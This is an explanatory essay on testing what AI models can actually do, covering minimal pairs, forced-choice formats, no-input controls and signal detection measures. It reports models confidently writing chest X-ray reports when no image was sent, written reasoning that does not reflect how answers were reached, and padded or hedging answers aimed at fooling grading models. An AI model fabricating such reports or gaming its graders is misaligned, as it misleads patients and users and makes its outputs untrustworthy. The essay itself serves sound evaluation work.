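# Testing what an AI model can do instead of taking its word for it

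## What a model says it can do, and what a test can show

Vision-language models are AI systems that take in pictures as well as text and answer questions about them. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5, to interpret a chest X-ray and say whether anything looked abnormal, but they didn't attach an X-ray. GPT-5 still returned a report in the usual radiologist's layout, with findings followed by an impression. It reported a heart of normal size, clear lungs, no fluid around the lungs and no sign of a collapsed lung, and gave the impression "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality detected".

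Even a careful reader couldn't tell from the report that the patient sent no scan, because the same report would have been correct for a healthy scan. It would help to send two scans, one with a collapsed lung and one without, and check whether the reports differ about the collapse.

There are, then, two kinds of evidence about what a model can do. A *self-description* is anything a model says about its own abilities, perceptions, knowledge, confidence or actions. "I can read X-rays" is a self-description, and so, less openly, is "the lungs are clear", because it implies that the model has the picture in front of it. A *discrimination test* varies one thing and checks whether the model's answers vary with it. (Discrimination here just means telling things apart.)

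The cleanest discrimination tests use a *forced choice*, in which the model must pick one of a fixed set of answers. Suppose a tester has a hundred X-rays, half of them with a collapsed lung, and presents them one at a time with the question "collapsed lung, yes or no?" The model can't earn credit for writing well, and pure guessing would get about fifty right. This is *chance level*, the score to expect from guessing without the relevant information. With four equally likely answers, it would be a quarter. Ninety correct answers out of a hundred are therefore much stronger evidence than one that the model can recognize a collapsed lung, provided that the questions themselves don't leak the answers, which Asadi and colleagues found they often do.

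### Why the talk and the ability come apart

A language model first learns by predicting what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. People wrote nearly all of that text, and they could see, count on their fingers and keep a number in mind. Radiologists, for example, wrote their reports after looking at X-rays, but a model can learn the pattern of those reports from the words alone and produce another without an X-ray. It can also write "let me picture that" or "I've double-checked the figures" without having pictured or checked anything.

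Developers then train the model further on the kinds of answers people prefer, which tend to be helpful and confident. A finished report fits that preference, but raters will score "I can't find an image" well only if they know the image was missing.

Training on pictures doesn't necessarily fix this. During that training, a model receives an image, a question and the expected answer. Asadi and colleagues suspect that it often learns something easier than looking at the image, because it has absorbed so much text that it can sometimes work out the likely answer from the question alone. This is a hypothesis, and they did not trace the mechanism inside any model.

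Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a related point about the reasoning that models write out before answering. Training rewards this text when the final answer is right, whether or not it describes how the model reached that answer, but readers take it for an explanation because it reads like one. In experiments the paper cites, researchers could often cut the reasoning short or put errors into it without changing the answer.

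A model's description of its own abilities can still be true. A model learns French from the same text that teaches it how people talk about French, and its claim that it can translate a French menu is usually correct. Developers also put accurate information about a model's tools and limits into its instructions and training data, and a self-description that draws on these can be as reliable as the manual. Sometimes an X-ray really is attached, and the model's report describes it. But a false self-description may be worded exactly like a true one.

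### Four combinations

A model may claim a capacity or deny it, and may have it or lack it.

A model can say it has an ability and be right. For example, a user photographs a textbook page, and the assistant says it can read the diagram and then does. There is decent evidence that this happens. Asadi and colleagues took a set of college-level picture questions and kept only the 428 that none of three leading models had answered correctly without the pictures. With the pictures restored, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 73% of them correctly, compared with the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options.

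A model can claim an ability it lacks, as with the chest X-ray. GPT-5 can accept images, but it had not received that scan. A user would likely encounter this problem when a photograph of a mole fails to upload and the model gives a confident opinion on the mole anyway.

The reverse error, denying an ability the model has, gets less attention. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training that makes models refuse when the scan is blank or is the wrong one. Invented descriptions became much rarer, but the models also began to refuse some valid scans. A model that refuses a valid scan may well be able to read it, and the only way to find out is to press it for an answer and score the result.

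Finally, a model can lack the capacity and say so, as when a user forgets to attach an image and the assistant replies that it sees none. Asadi and colleagues noticed that ordinary chat apps do this more often than the same companies' models do when programmers call them directly. Even this correct denial may be unreliable. Adding a line of text that mentioned one attachment made the apps invent images again, which suggests that the denial depended on the words around the question rather than on a check for an image.

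### Human precedents

Psychologists found a gap between what people report about themselves and what they do long before chatbots existed. The best-known source is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewers raised it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them.

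Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people arrive at such explanations by consulting a general theory of what usually causes what, rather than by looking inward. Knit and sheerness seem like plausible reasons to like a pair of stockings, while its place on the table does not. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea in an experiment. Women read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five details, such as her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant and then said how each detail had affected their judgments. Their accounts correlated 0.94 with the true effects when they judged her intelligence (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), but −0.31 when they judged how much they liked her. Outsiders who had never seen the file estimated what such details would do, and they were just as accurate on intelligence,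 at 0.98, and just as poor on the other judgments.

A correct self-report is not enough to show self-knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report should count as evidence of awareness only when it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation. This standard applies fairly well to AI. A model's report that it is good at summarising and weak at long multiplication may be correct and still only repeat what any well-read outsider would say about language models.

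The stocking study is less conclusive about people than its fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies could not show that people are never accurate. Smith and Miller objected in 1978, as Šekrst and Geld note, that a pattern across a group cannot establish what any one member had access to. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the study tests the wrong thing, since introspection is about the process of deciding and not about what triggered it. Psychologists have also long separated reports of what people were attending to during a task, which can be good data, from explanations of why they acted as they did, which need extra inference.

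The parallel with models is also limited. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could see the stockings and choose between them, but they were wrong about why they chose as they did. The study gives no reason to doubt people's reports that they can see.

Anton's syndrome is a rare condition in which damage at the back of the brain, usually from a stroke, leaves a person blind while they maintain that nothing is wrong. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a man of 61 who could give his name, identify the hospital and the month, and follow simple commands. He said he could see, but he did not blink when something moved towards his eyes. When shown a pair of scissors, he reported a white coat. Another time he misnamed a watch and, when corrected, insisted he had named it properly. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula,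 Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects, denied any loss of sight and gave invented accounts of her surroundings.

These cases show that a person can talk coherently about seeing, apparently without intending to deceive, while almost completely blind. Ferreira and colleagues could not rule out that delirium had affected some of the man's answers. The case of the missing X-ray is strikingly similar, but only in behaviour. The patients had seen for decades, and according to current theories, an injury had disrupted the brain's ability to notice that vision no longer worked as expected. GPT-5, which had suffered no injury, received a message without a picture and may never have had a reliable way to notice that one was missing.

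The opposite disorder also exists. Chinweuba and Knynenburg (2025), in *“I Cannot See”; Inverse Anton’s Syndrome*, describe a 46-year-old man who insisted he was blind while moving about unaided and filling in questionnaires. His doctors treated his condition as a psychiatric problem.

People with blindsight, which results from damage to the primary visual cortex, may report seeing nothing in part of their visual field and yet answer correctly about what was there when an experimenter makes them choose. The first famous patient, known as DB, had to say whether a shape was an X or an O, or whether lines were horizontal or vertical. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, he scored well above chance, and better with larger shapes. An interview would have missed this ability, which the forced choices revealed.

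Researchers still dispute what DB's result shows about consciousness. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* presents the deflationary view that such patients have weak conscious vision but are cautious about calling it sight. When given a four-step scale instead of a yes-or-no question, they often report a faint experience, which seems to make the result less puzzling. *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence against this view, including patients who are better at choosing between two stimuli than at saying whether one was present, even after a correction for the difference between the tasks. It also describes "blindsense", a newer and contested finding that some patients reliably report feeling that something is there, though they do no better than chance in forced choice. If the finding holds up, a report can contain information that a particular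 test misses, but the researchers could establish this only by scoring the reports against a record of when a stimulus had appeared.

The method used to test blindsight can also be used to test AI models. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* points out that machines and simple animals discriminate without any apparent experience. So if a model can tell an X from an O, the test shows that information about the shape reaches its answers. No score of this kind can settle whether the model sees anything in the sense that puzzles people about DB.

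### Necessary and not sufficient

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives the basic reasoning behind discrimination tests. If a model cannot tell apart two inputs that call for different answers, it will give the same answer to both, and at least one of those answers will be wrong. Any task that depends on the difference between two things therefore requires telling them apart. For example, if the model never receives the scan, a request about a healthy chest is identical to a request about a collapsed lung, and however well the model writes reports, it can get both right only by luck.

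Luck can affect a model's score because chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Mahran counts the random draw as part of the input. Testers account for this randomness by running enough trials to compare the score with chance level.

The same argument applies to a model's description of its own abilities, because that description is also an output. If the model can't distinguish two X-rays, its description will be the same whichever one it receives, so it can't reveal that the X-rays differ. Someone who can tell them apart has to supply the pair to test the model.

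Being able to tell inputs apart doesn't guarantee being able to use the difference, though. A program that copies its input to its output responds differently to every input but can't do anything else with them. Derrien and colleagues describe a human example, a patient with blindsight called GY, who succeeded at an ordinary choice task in his blind field. His score dropped to chance when the experimenters wanted the opposite answer, so that an arrow pointing left, for example, called for "right". The difference between the arrows affected his responses in the first task, but he couldn't use it in one that was only slightly less direct. Similarly, a model that reliably separates collapsed lungs from healthy ones has shown an ability that writing the fluent report didn't require, but it might still misjudge how serious the collapse is or recommend the wrong treatment. A low score is harder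 to interpret, because a model that can tell two things apart can also behave exactly like one that can't, as Mahran proves.

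## Designing a test that only the capacity can pass

Suppose a vision-language model claims that it can tell which of two lines is longer. A tester shows it a drawing of two lines, asks which is longer, and gets the correct answer, "the top one". The model may have compared the lines. It may also just tend to answer "top", or have recognized a textbook figure and repeated what people usually write about it. To find out whether the model can compare lines, the tester has to design the test so that answering in these other ways leads to a bad score.

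### From a claim to a minimal pair

The tester starts by finding two situations that call for different answers, such as a drawing in which the top line is longer and one in which the bottom line is. "I can see the lines" is too vague to test, because a model could give that answer whatever the lines looked like. The tester also has to choose the size of the difference, because a model might detect that one line is twice as long as the other and still miss a difference of 2%. A testable version of the claim would be that the model can tell which of two horizontal lines in a clean drawing is longer when their lengths differ by 10%.

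The next step is to make a *minimal pair*, two test items that differ only in the feature under test. In one drawing the top line is 110 units long and the bottom line 100, and in the other the lengths are swapped. Colour, thickness and spacing stay the same. If the longer line were always red, a model could pass by picking the red line. When both lines start at the left edge, a model can pass by checking which one extends further right instead of comparing lengths, so the tester shifts the lines sideways from one pair to the next.

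Minimal pairs are harder to make from photographs. In *MultiInpaintCOCO*, Manea, Libovický and Rösch (2026) use pairs in which image-editing software has replaced one object and one keyword in the caption changes to match. For example, a man feeds an elephant over a fence in one picture and a giraffe in the other. They checked 1,260 pairs by hand and kept 953. In many of the rest, the edit left visible flaws or was too slight to justify a different caption.

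A tester can also vary the difficulty in steps. This is standard in psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how perception depends on physical quantities such as brightness or length. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to AI models by showing them patterns at many levels of contrast, ten times each, and plotting how often the model reports seeing them. *Artificial mental phenomena* (Liang and Acuna, 2019) explains how to read such a curve. The *point of subjective equivalence* is where the answers split evenly, and the *just-noticeable difference* is how much the stimulus must change before the answers reliably shift. If a model splits evenly between "top" and "bottom" only when the top line is 5% longer, it is biased towards "bottom". If it needs a 15% difference before its answers shift, it fails the test of the claim about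 10%, but it can still compare lines.

### Choosing the answer format

The tester can ask "Is the top line longer?" and accept yes or no. In a two-alternative forced choice, the question becomes "Which line is longer, top or bottom?" Multiple choice adds more options, such as "they are the same length". A free-answer prompt, such as "Compare these two lines", gives no options.

Psychophysicists prefer simple responses to verbal reports, which Liang and Acuna describe as prone to noise and easier to fake. But simple responses are open to *answer bias*, a tendency to give one answer whatever the item shows. If the question is "Is the top line longer?", a model biased towards "yes" will do well whenever the top line is longer. Asking "top or bottom?" removes the bias towards "yes", but the model may still be biased towards "top" or towards whichever option comes first. Manea and colleagues control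 for order by presenting the options in both orders and giving credit only if the model is right both times.

Adding options to a multiple-choice question makes lucky guesses rarer. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a test of intuition about how AI models train, varied the number of options from two to ten and found that a simple formula fitted the scores of all four models. If a model knows the answer to a share *a* of the questions and guesses among *k* options on the rest, its accuracy should be about *a* + (1 − *a*)/*k*. A model that knows 40% of the answers would score 70% with two options, 55% with four and 46% with ten. The formula leaves out partial knowledge, such as ruling out half the options.

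However, the options can also contain clues to the right answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It got 41% right on MMLU-Pro, a widely used exam with ten options per question, where guessing would give 10%. It got 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, which has two options per question and was created because people could beat the first version by choosing the odd one out. These scores show that shortcuts exist, but Chandak and colleagues accept that a model which can see the question need not use them. Without the special training, the same small model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro.

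Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, argue that it isn't always a flaw when a model can answer correctly from the options alone. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 56% of a set of school science questions this way. Balepur and colleagues read the reasoning that three other models wrote out and found some silly cues, such as one number looking "messier" than the others, but the models more often recalled facts or tried to work out the missing question. When a model tried to work out the question and got the item right, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it got the item wrong. Guessing the question takes some knowledge of science, so the score partly reflects that knowledge. Written reasoning can mislead, though Balepur and colleagues did check that it was consistent with the answers. This defence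 doesn't help with a test of sight, because a model can infer what someone asked about a picture without looking at it.

They also show how to repair a leaky item. One question asked which object best demonstrates a heat-releasing reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. When shown only the options, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because everything else belonged in a kitchen. After they replaced the engine with a gas stove, it chose the bottle and got the item wrong.

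A model can also score well above chance on a test of video understanding without seeing the videos. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) gave Gemini 3.6 Flash six benchmarks (published sets of test questions) with and without the videos. On one, it scored 80.6% with the videos and 47.6% without them, where guessing would give 20%. The content of the answer options helped the model. Their order had little effect, since shuffling them never changed a score by more than 1.3 points.

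Chandak and colleagues prefer to drop the multiple-choice options. The model answers in its own words, and a second model, given the correct answer, decides whether the two match. On a set of competition mathematics problems, they measured how closely several grading methods agreed with a reliable rule-based checker, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Matching by a very small model scored 0.97, multiple choice scored 0.26, and a far larger model that judged the answers without the reference scored 0.72. However, many exam questions make sense only with their options or have several right answers, and Chandak and colleagues had to remove more than half of the questions in the two sets they converted for these reasons.

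A model can also waffle in a free answer. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tried to fool the matching models with padded answers, answers that hedged between several possibilities and answers that contradicted themselves. These mostly scored lower than plain ones, except with one small matching model, which gave inflated marks and sometimes passed every answer in a set. Grading by right or wrong was also harder to exploit than grading on a scale. Piercy and colleagues had more trouble with descriptions of videos, where two judge models, both given the correct answers, differed by up to 11.9 percentage points in how many of the same responses they accepted. Matching may work so much better in mathematics because a number can't be partly right, as a long description can.

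Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, defend a modified form of multiple choice. Across 15 benchmarks and 27 models, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance as long as the model reasoned only before seeing the options. Large models that could reason after seeing them scored higher than their free-text answers warranted. Raman and colleagues measure the excess with the same guessing arithmetic as above. A model that answers half the questions correctly in free text should score 62.5% with four options, because it knows half the answers and correctly guesses a quarter of the rest. If it scores 75%, the extra 12.5 points came from the options. They also sometimes replaced the right answer with "No other option is correct", which makes elimination riskier.

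Answer options can also lower a model's score. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) removed them from a test about what characters in a story believe. Scores rose for models that reason before answering, apparently because they had been looking for ways to justify an option, but the score of a model that answered directly fell from 0.557 to 0.510.

A forced choice is the better format for the two lines because the answer is one word, which doesn't take a second model to grade. Free answers suit questions about knowledge, where a list of options reveals too much. The options "top" and "bottom" reveal nothing about the answer if both drawings in the pair have the same options and the right answers are opposite.

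### Balancing the answers

A model could pass many older picture tests without using the pictures. *NaturalBench* (2024) cites a popular benchmark in which the answer to "Does this artwork exist in the form of a painting?" was yes 97.5% of the time, so a model that always said yes would have been right on almost every one of those questions.

*NaturalBench* is a benchmark that addresses the problem by grouping its items in fours. Each group combines two images with two questions, and the right answers alternate. In the line example, drawing A has the longer line on top and drawing B has it at the bottom. The questions are "Is the top line longer?" and "Is the bottom line longer?" The answers are yes and no for A, and no and yes for B. A model can earn credit at four levels: for a single item, for one question answered correctly on both images (a question pair), for both questions answered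 correctly on one image (an image pair), or for all four items (a group).

A model that always answers "yes" gets two of the four items right, or 50%. But it is wrong on one image for each question and on one question for each image, so it gets no pairs or groups right. Random guessing also gets 50% of single items right on average, but only 25% of question pairs (½ × ½) and 6.25% of whole groups (½ × ½ × ½ × ½).

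| Who or what answers | Single items | Question pairs | Image pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Yes" to one question and "no" to the other, whatever the image | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Coin-flipping | 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 66.4% | 39.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.0% | 55.1% |
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 95.0% | 92.1% |

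The second row shows a model that reads the questions but ignores the pictures. It scores respectably on image pairs but gets no question pairs right, so question pairs are the better test of whether a model uses the pictures.

The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and the gap between their item scores and group scores is less serious than it looks. If o3 got each item right 86.1% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get all four right 0.861⁴ of the time, or 55%. It scored almost exactly that, so its group score is not evidence that it ignored the pictures. The larger version of LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, got 68.9% of items right. With random errors, it would get 22.5% of groups right, but it got 14.8%, as we would expect if it often gave the same answer for both images.

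Answer bias explains many of the failures. Many of the models tended to answer "yes" or choose option B. When the *NaturalBench* researchers adjusted GPT-4o's threshold so that it had to answer differently for the two images, its score on question pairs rose from 65% to 94%. The images had been shifting its preference in the right direction, but often not far enough to overcome the bias. This adjustment depends on the tester knowing that the answers differ, which an ordinary user wouldn't know. The statistic d′ is a more general way to separate sensitivity from bias.

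The choice of images makes the test harder than everyday use. The researchers looked for pairs of photographs that older image-matching models had confused, had ChatGPT write questions to tell them apart, and kept an item only if two people agreed on the answer. Leaks can also return in the released benchmark. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) found 406 images in both its training and test portions, so a model that used the training portion could have been trained on test images.

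### Controls

A *no-input control* asks the same questions with the picture, sound or other evidence removed. If the questions are well designed, the score should drop to chance. It should do so in the two-line test, because nothing in "top or bottom?" favours either answer.

Tests of hearing often fail this check. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, ran eight models that accept sound on three benchmarks, then repeated the questions without the recordings. The models kept between 60% and 72% of their scores. One item asked for the source of a "moo" sound, which a model can answer from the text alone. The researchers left the audio out instead of playing silence, because silence can disturb a model's answers. This may matter less for video, since Piercy and colleagues got much the same scores from a black screen as from no video.

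Those percentages are somewhat inflated because they include lucky guesses. On the first benchmark, the models averaged 68.6% with sound and 44.6% without, and guessing would give 25%. Above chance, they kept 19.6 of 43.6 points without sound, or 45%, so nearly half of their apparent hearing ability still came from the text. On free-answer questions in another of the benchmarks, the models scored slightly higher without sound (67.9%) than with it (66.0%).

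In *Don't CLAP*, Cheng and Lerch (2026) found something similar in music. They paired recordings of two instruments with a true caption, such as "a distorted guitar and a clean piano", and a false one that swapped the adjectives. Qwen2-Audio, a fairly small model that takes in sound and text, picked the true caption for 68.2% of the timbre pairs from the text alone, presumably because distorted guitars are more common than distorted pianos. Adding the sound lowered its score to 63.9%.

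The model may have scored four points lower with sound only because the two conditions used different formats. Without sound, it chose between two captions, while with sound it judged one caption at a time, yes or no. Cheng and Lerch also split the pairs by whether the model had chosen correctly from text alone. With sound, it was correct on 65% of the pairs it had got right and 62% of those it had got wrong. The second figure would have been far lower if the model had followed only the text, so the sound probably did affect its answers about timbre, even though its total score fell.

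The total was misleading in the other direction when the captions described which instrument plays the melody. Adding the sound raised the score from 0.679 to 0.720, but the model was mostly repeating its guesses from text. It was correct on 86% of the pairs it had got right from text and only 42% of those it had got wrong. A tester should therefore compare individual answers as well as totals.

Cheng and Lerch then built a set in which text couldn't help. They mixed each track twice, for example with the guitar entering first in one version and the piano in the other, so that each caption is true of only one version. Qwen2-Audio had scored 0.690 on ordinary recordings when the captions described which instrument enters first. It scored 0.537 on the mirrored set, and the four other models were also near chance. Cheng and Lerch point out that the artificial editing may have made these clips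 unfamiliar to the models.

Reversing the input does the same for pictures. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the fins at their ends point in different directions. A model that calls one line longer may be responding to the fins, or it may have recognized the figure and repeated what people say about it. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, drew new versions of 25 illusions in a normal form, a reversed form and a control form without the elements that cause the illusion. Reversing a figure like the Müller-Lyer makes the other line look longer. Among the answers that named a side, he counted how many named the illusory one, pooling the normal and reversed drawings so that a model that always answered "top" would score 50%.

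When asked which line in the Müller-Lyer figure looked longer, Claude Sonnet 5.5 always chose the line that the fins make look longer to people. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, answering without reasoning first, chose that line 47% of the time, so its answers followed something other than the fins. In control drawings with a real 10% difference, Sonnet chose the longer, larger or lighter side at least 99% of the time, so it could evidently see differences of that size.

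Three black discs with wedges cut out of them can make people see a triangle that isn't there, but not if the wedges face outwards. Watanabe's models reported a triangle in 90% to 100% of trials with the outward-facing wedges, which were the control. For this figure and four others (one of them only in Haiku's case), the models seem to have recognized the general shape and given the well-known answer for the original. Without the control drawings, the test would have counted this as seeing the illusion.

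Another control is to keep the wording of the request but attach the wrong picture, either the other drawing from the pair or something unrelated, such as two circles. The model's answer should match the new picture, or the model should object that there are no lines. Accompanying text needs the same check, because a file name or a remark can supply the answer. Watanabe falsely told the models that one side was slightly larger, then asked which looked larger. When Sonnet named a side on the control drawings, it chose the one he had mentioned about 84% of the time.

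Finally, the tester rewords the question. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) asks whether two lines "are equal in length" and then whether they "have the same length", and a model that compares the lines should give the same answer to both. The rewording has to preserve the meaning, and it is easy to miss a change like the one from "Which line looks longer?" to "Which line is actually longer?" When Watanabe asked the second kind of question, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. The tester can also ask which line is *shorter*, and the model should then name the other line.

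### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

Before running the test, the tester should write down what result would count against the claim. Afterwards it is too easy to explain away a bad score by saying the lines were too thin, or to pick whichever wording of the question scored best. For the two lines, the tester might decide that the model passes if it gets at least 80% of groups right when the lengths differ by 10%, with rewordings included. The tester should also specify what results the controls must give. If the model beats chance without the drawings, the items give away the answer, and the tester has to fix them before drawing any conclusion. If it fails even when one line is twice as long as the other, it may have misunderstood the instructions or never received the picture.

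The plan also has to specify how to interpret the answers. On one of the video benchmarks, Piercy and colleagues found that the official scoring program rejected letters in brackets, the format Gemini used for 562 of 868 answers in the run without video. That run scored 17.3% under the official program and 50.8% under more tolerant scoring of the same answers. The plan also needs a rule for refusals and for answers such as "they look about the same".

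Someone should check the answer key too. Piercy and colleagues corrected 20.5% of the keys in another of their benchmarks. Multiple choice can hide such errors. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) audited 67 question templates and flagged 19 as defective. Removing them raised scores by 6 to 18 points when models had to calculate the answer, but by only 2 to 6 points when they chose from a list. The key is easy to get right for drawn lines, because the program that draws them can record their lengths.

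## Scoring the test: chance, answer bias and number of trials

Suppose a tester shows a model 200 chest X-rays, half of them with a collapsed lung, and asks each time whether the lung has collapsed. The model says yes to 90 of the 100 collapsed lungs and to 70 of the 100 healthy ones, so it gets 120 of the 200 right, or 60%. That score, which looks barely better than guessing, depends on both how well the model tells the scans apart and how readily it says yes.

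Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell cases apart from bias toward one answer. Psychologists first used it to study perception and later applied it to memory, juries and medical diagnosis. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give an example from radiology. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America observed that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. The theory helped show that this was partly because some radiologists needed less evidence than others to call an X-ray abnormal.

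### Sensitivity and answer bias

A *hit* is a "yes" when the lung has collapsed, and a *false alarm* is a "yes" when it hasn't. In the example, the hit rate, H, is 0.90 and the false-alarm rate, F, is 0.70.

The theory assumes that each scan gives the model some amount of evidence for a collapse, and that the model answers yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the *criterion*. Scans of collapsed lungs give more evidence on average, but the amount varies, so some scans of healthy lungs give more evidence than some scans of collapsed ones. In the simplest version, the evidence from each kind of scan follows a bell curve, and the two curves are equally wide.

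Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, the usual unit for the width of a bell curve. To calculate it, the tester converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve. The function z does this: z(p) is the point that has a proportion p of the curve below it. So z(0.5) is 0, the centre, while z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formulas are:

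d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The number c is the criterion's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is zero when there is no answer bias, negative when the model leans towards "yes" and positive when it leans towards "no". For the X-rays, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.70) is 0.52, so d′ is about 0.76 and c is about −0.90.

An unbiased model with the same sensitivity would have its criterion halfway between the curves, d′/2 from each centre. Its accuracy would be Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position back into a proportion. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) uses a more general version of this formula for people's memory of words. With a d′ of 0.76, the unbiased model's accuracy would be 65%, so bias lowered the tested model's accuracy by about five percentage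 points.

| Model | Hits in 100 | False alarms in 100 | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, leans towards "yes" | 90 | 70 | 60% | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| B, leans towards "no" | 30 | 10 | 60% | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| C, no bias | 62 | 38 | 62% | 0.61 | 0 |

Model C has the highest accuracy but the lowest sensitivity. Models A and B have the same accuracy and sensitivity, but B misses 70 collapsed lungs while A misses 10, a difference that would matter a great deal to a hospital.

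The formulas don't work when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. A common correction calculates the rate for x "yes" answers in n trials as (x + 0.5)/(n + 1). Its advocates apply it to every rate, not just 0 and 1. With this correction, a perfect score on 50 collapsed and 50 healthy scans gives a d′ of about 4.7, and a perfect score on 100 of each gives about 5.2. The difference comes entirely from the number of trials, so a d′ that high mostly means that the test was too easy to measure the model's ability.

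Ideally, d′ would stay the same when only the bias changes. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether an AI had written a text, and the prompt varied the stated share of AI texts. Raising that share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion, c, in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards "AI". In the other 24, the models gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the prompt said. On average, c moved by 1.19 and d′ by only 0.14. In the 14 comparisons where the models used both answers freely, c moved reliably every time, while d′ did so in three. So d′ is nearly independent of bias, but c depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a tester who rewords the question should expect it to change.

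The same formulas work outside perception. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies them to models that must decide when to act, where a false alarm means acting when they shouldn't.

The assumption of equally wide curves can matter a lot when models differ in bias. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) gives a replacement for d′ that allows for unequal widths:

dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × (s × z(H) − z(F))

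Here s is the width of the "healthy" curve divided by the width of the "collapsed" one. If s is 1, this equals d′. If s is 0.8, model A's sensitivity falls to 0.55 while model C's stays at 0.61, and their order reverses. Yes-or-no answers alone aren't enough to estimate s; that requires graded answers, such as confidence ratings. Without them, it is safer to compare models with similar values of c, or to switch to a format less prone to bias.

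### Two-alternative trials

In a two-alternative forced choice, the tester shows a collapsed lung and a healthy one together and asks which is collapsed. The model can pick the scan with stronger evidence of collapse, so it doesn't need a criterion. The difference in evidence is d′ on average, with a standard deviation of √2 because both scans vary, so the model is right with probability Φ(d′/√2). For a d′ of 0.76 this is 70%, compared with 65% for unbiased yes-or-no answers and 60% for model A's biased ones. All three scores reflect the same sensitivity, so a tester shouldn't compare raw accuracy across formats.

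Solving the formula for d′ gives d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct). This applies when every trial contains one item of each kind and the model has no preference for a position. The drawing of two lines qualifies because it shows both the longer and the shorter line. The tester should instead score a single X-ray with the options "collapsed" and "healthy" as a yes-or-no test, because it has two possible answers but only one scan.

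If the model favours one position, the tester can count "top" answers as hits when the top line is longer and as false alarms when it isn't, then divide z(H) − z(F) by √2.

A model can also pass a forced-choice test by elimination. Suppose a small dot appears in either the top or the bottom half of each picture, and the model can detect it only in the top half. It can still get every trial right by answering "bottom" whenever it detects nothing. To catch this, Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues (2013), in *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects*, recommend adding trials with no dot and allowing the answer "neither". They also show that the results can't be analysed properly with a separate yes-or-no calculation for each half, because each answer depends on the evidence from both halves.

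### Telling individual animals apart

Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, used d′ and c to test whether models can recognize an individual animal. The task in this part of their benchmark, Bio-VQA, is to judge whether two photographs show the same animal. The pictures come from catalogues of whale sharks, beluga whales, spotted hyenas, leopards and Grevy's zebras, and half of the pairs show the same individual. The results cover 270,000 answers from eighteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, and may not hold for larger commercial models.

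On randomly chosen pairs, the best model, Qwen3-VL-32B, had a d′ of 0.70 and was right 64% of the time. Seventeen of the 18 models were biased towards answering "yes". Six were so biased that Rayeed and colleagues avoid using their raw accuracy.

Two models from the same developer show the problem with using accuracy as the score. Qwen3-VL-30B got 60.2% of the pairs right and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B got 55.9%, but the smaller model had the higher d′, 0.66 against 0.52. The smaller model's c was −1.32, which corresponds to saying yes to roughly 95% of the matching pairs and 84% of the others. The larger model had almost no bias. The reversal is not very secure, because the gap in d′ is 0.14 and its margin of error is about 0.12, by a rough calculation that treats the pairs as independent. It also assumes the curves are equally wide.

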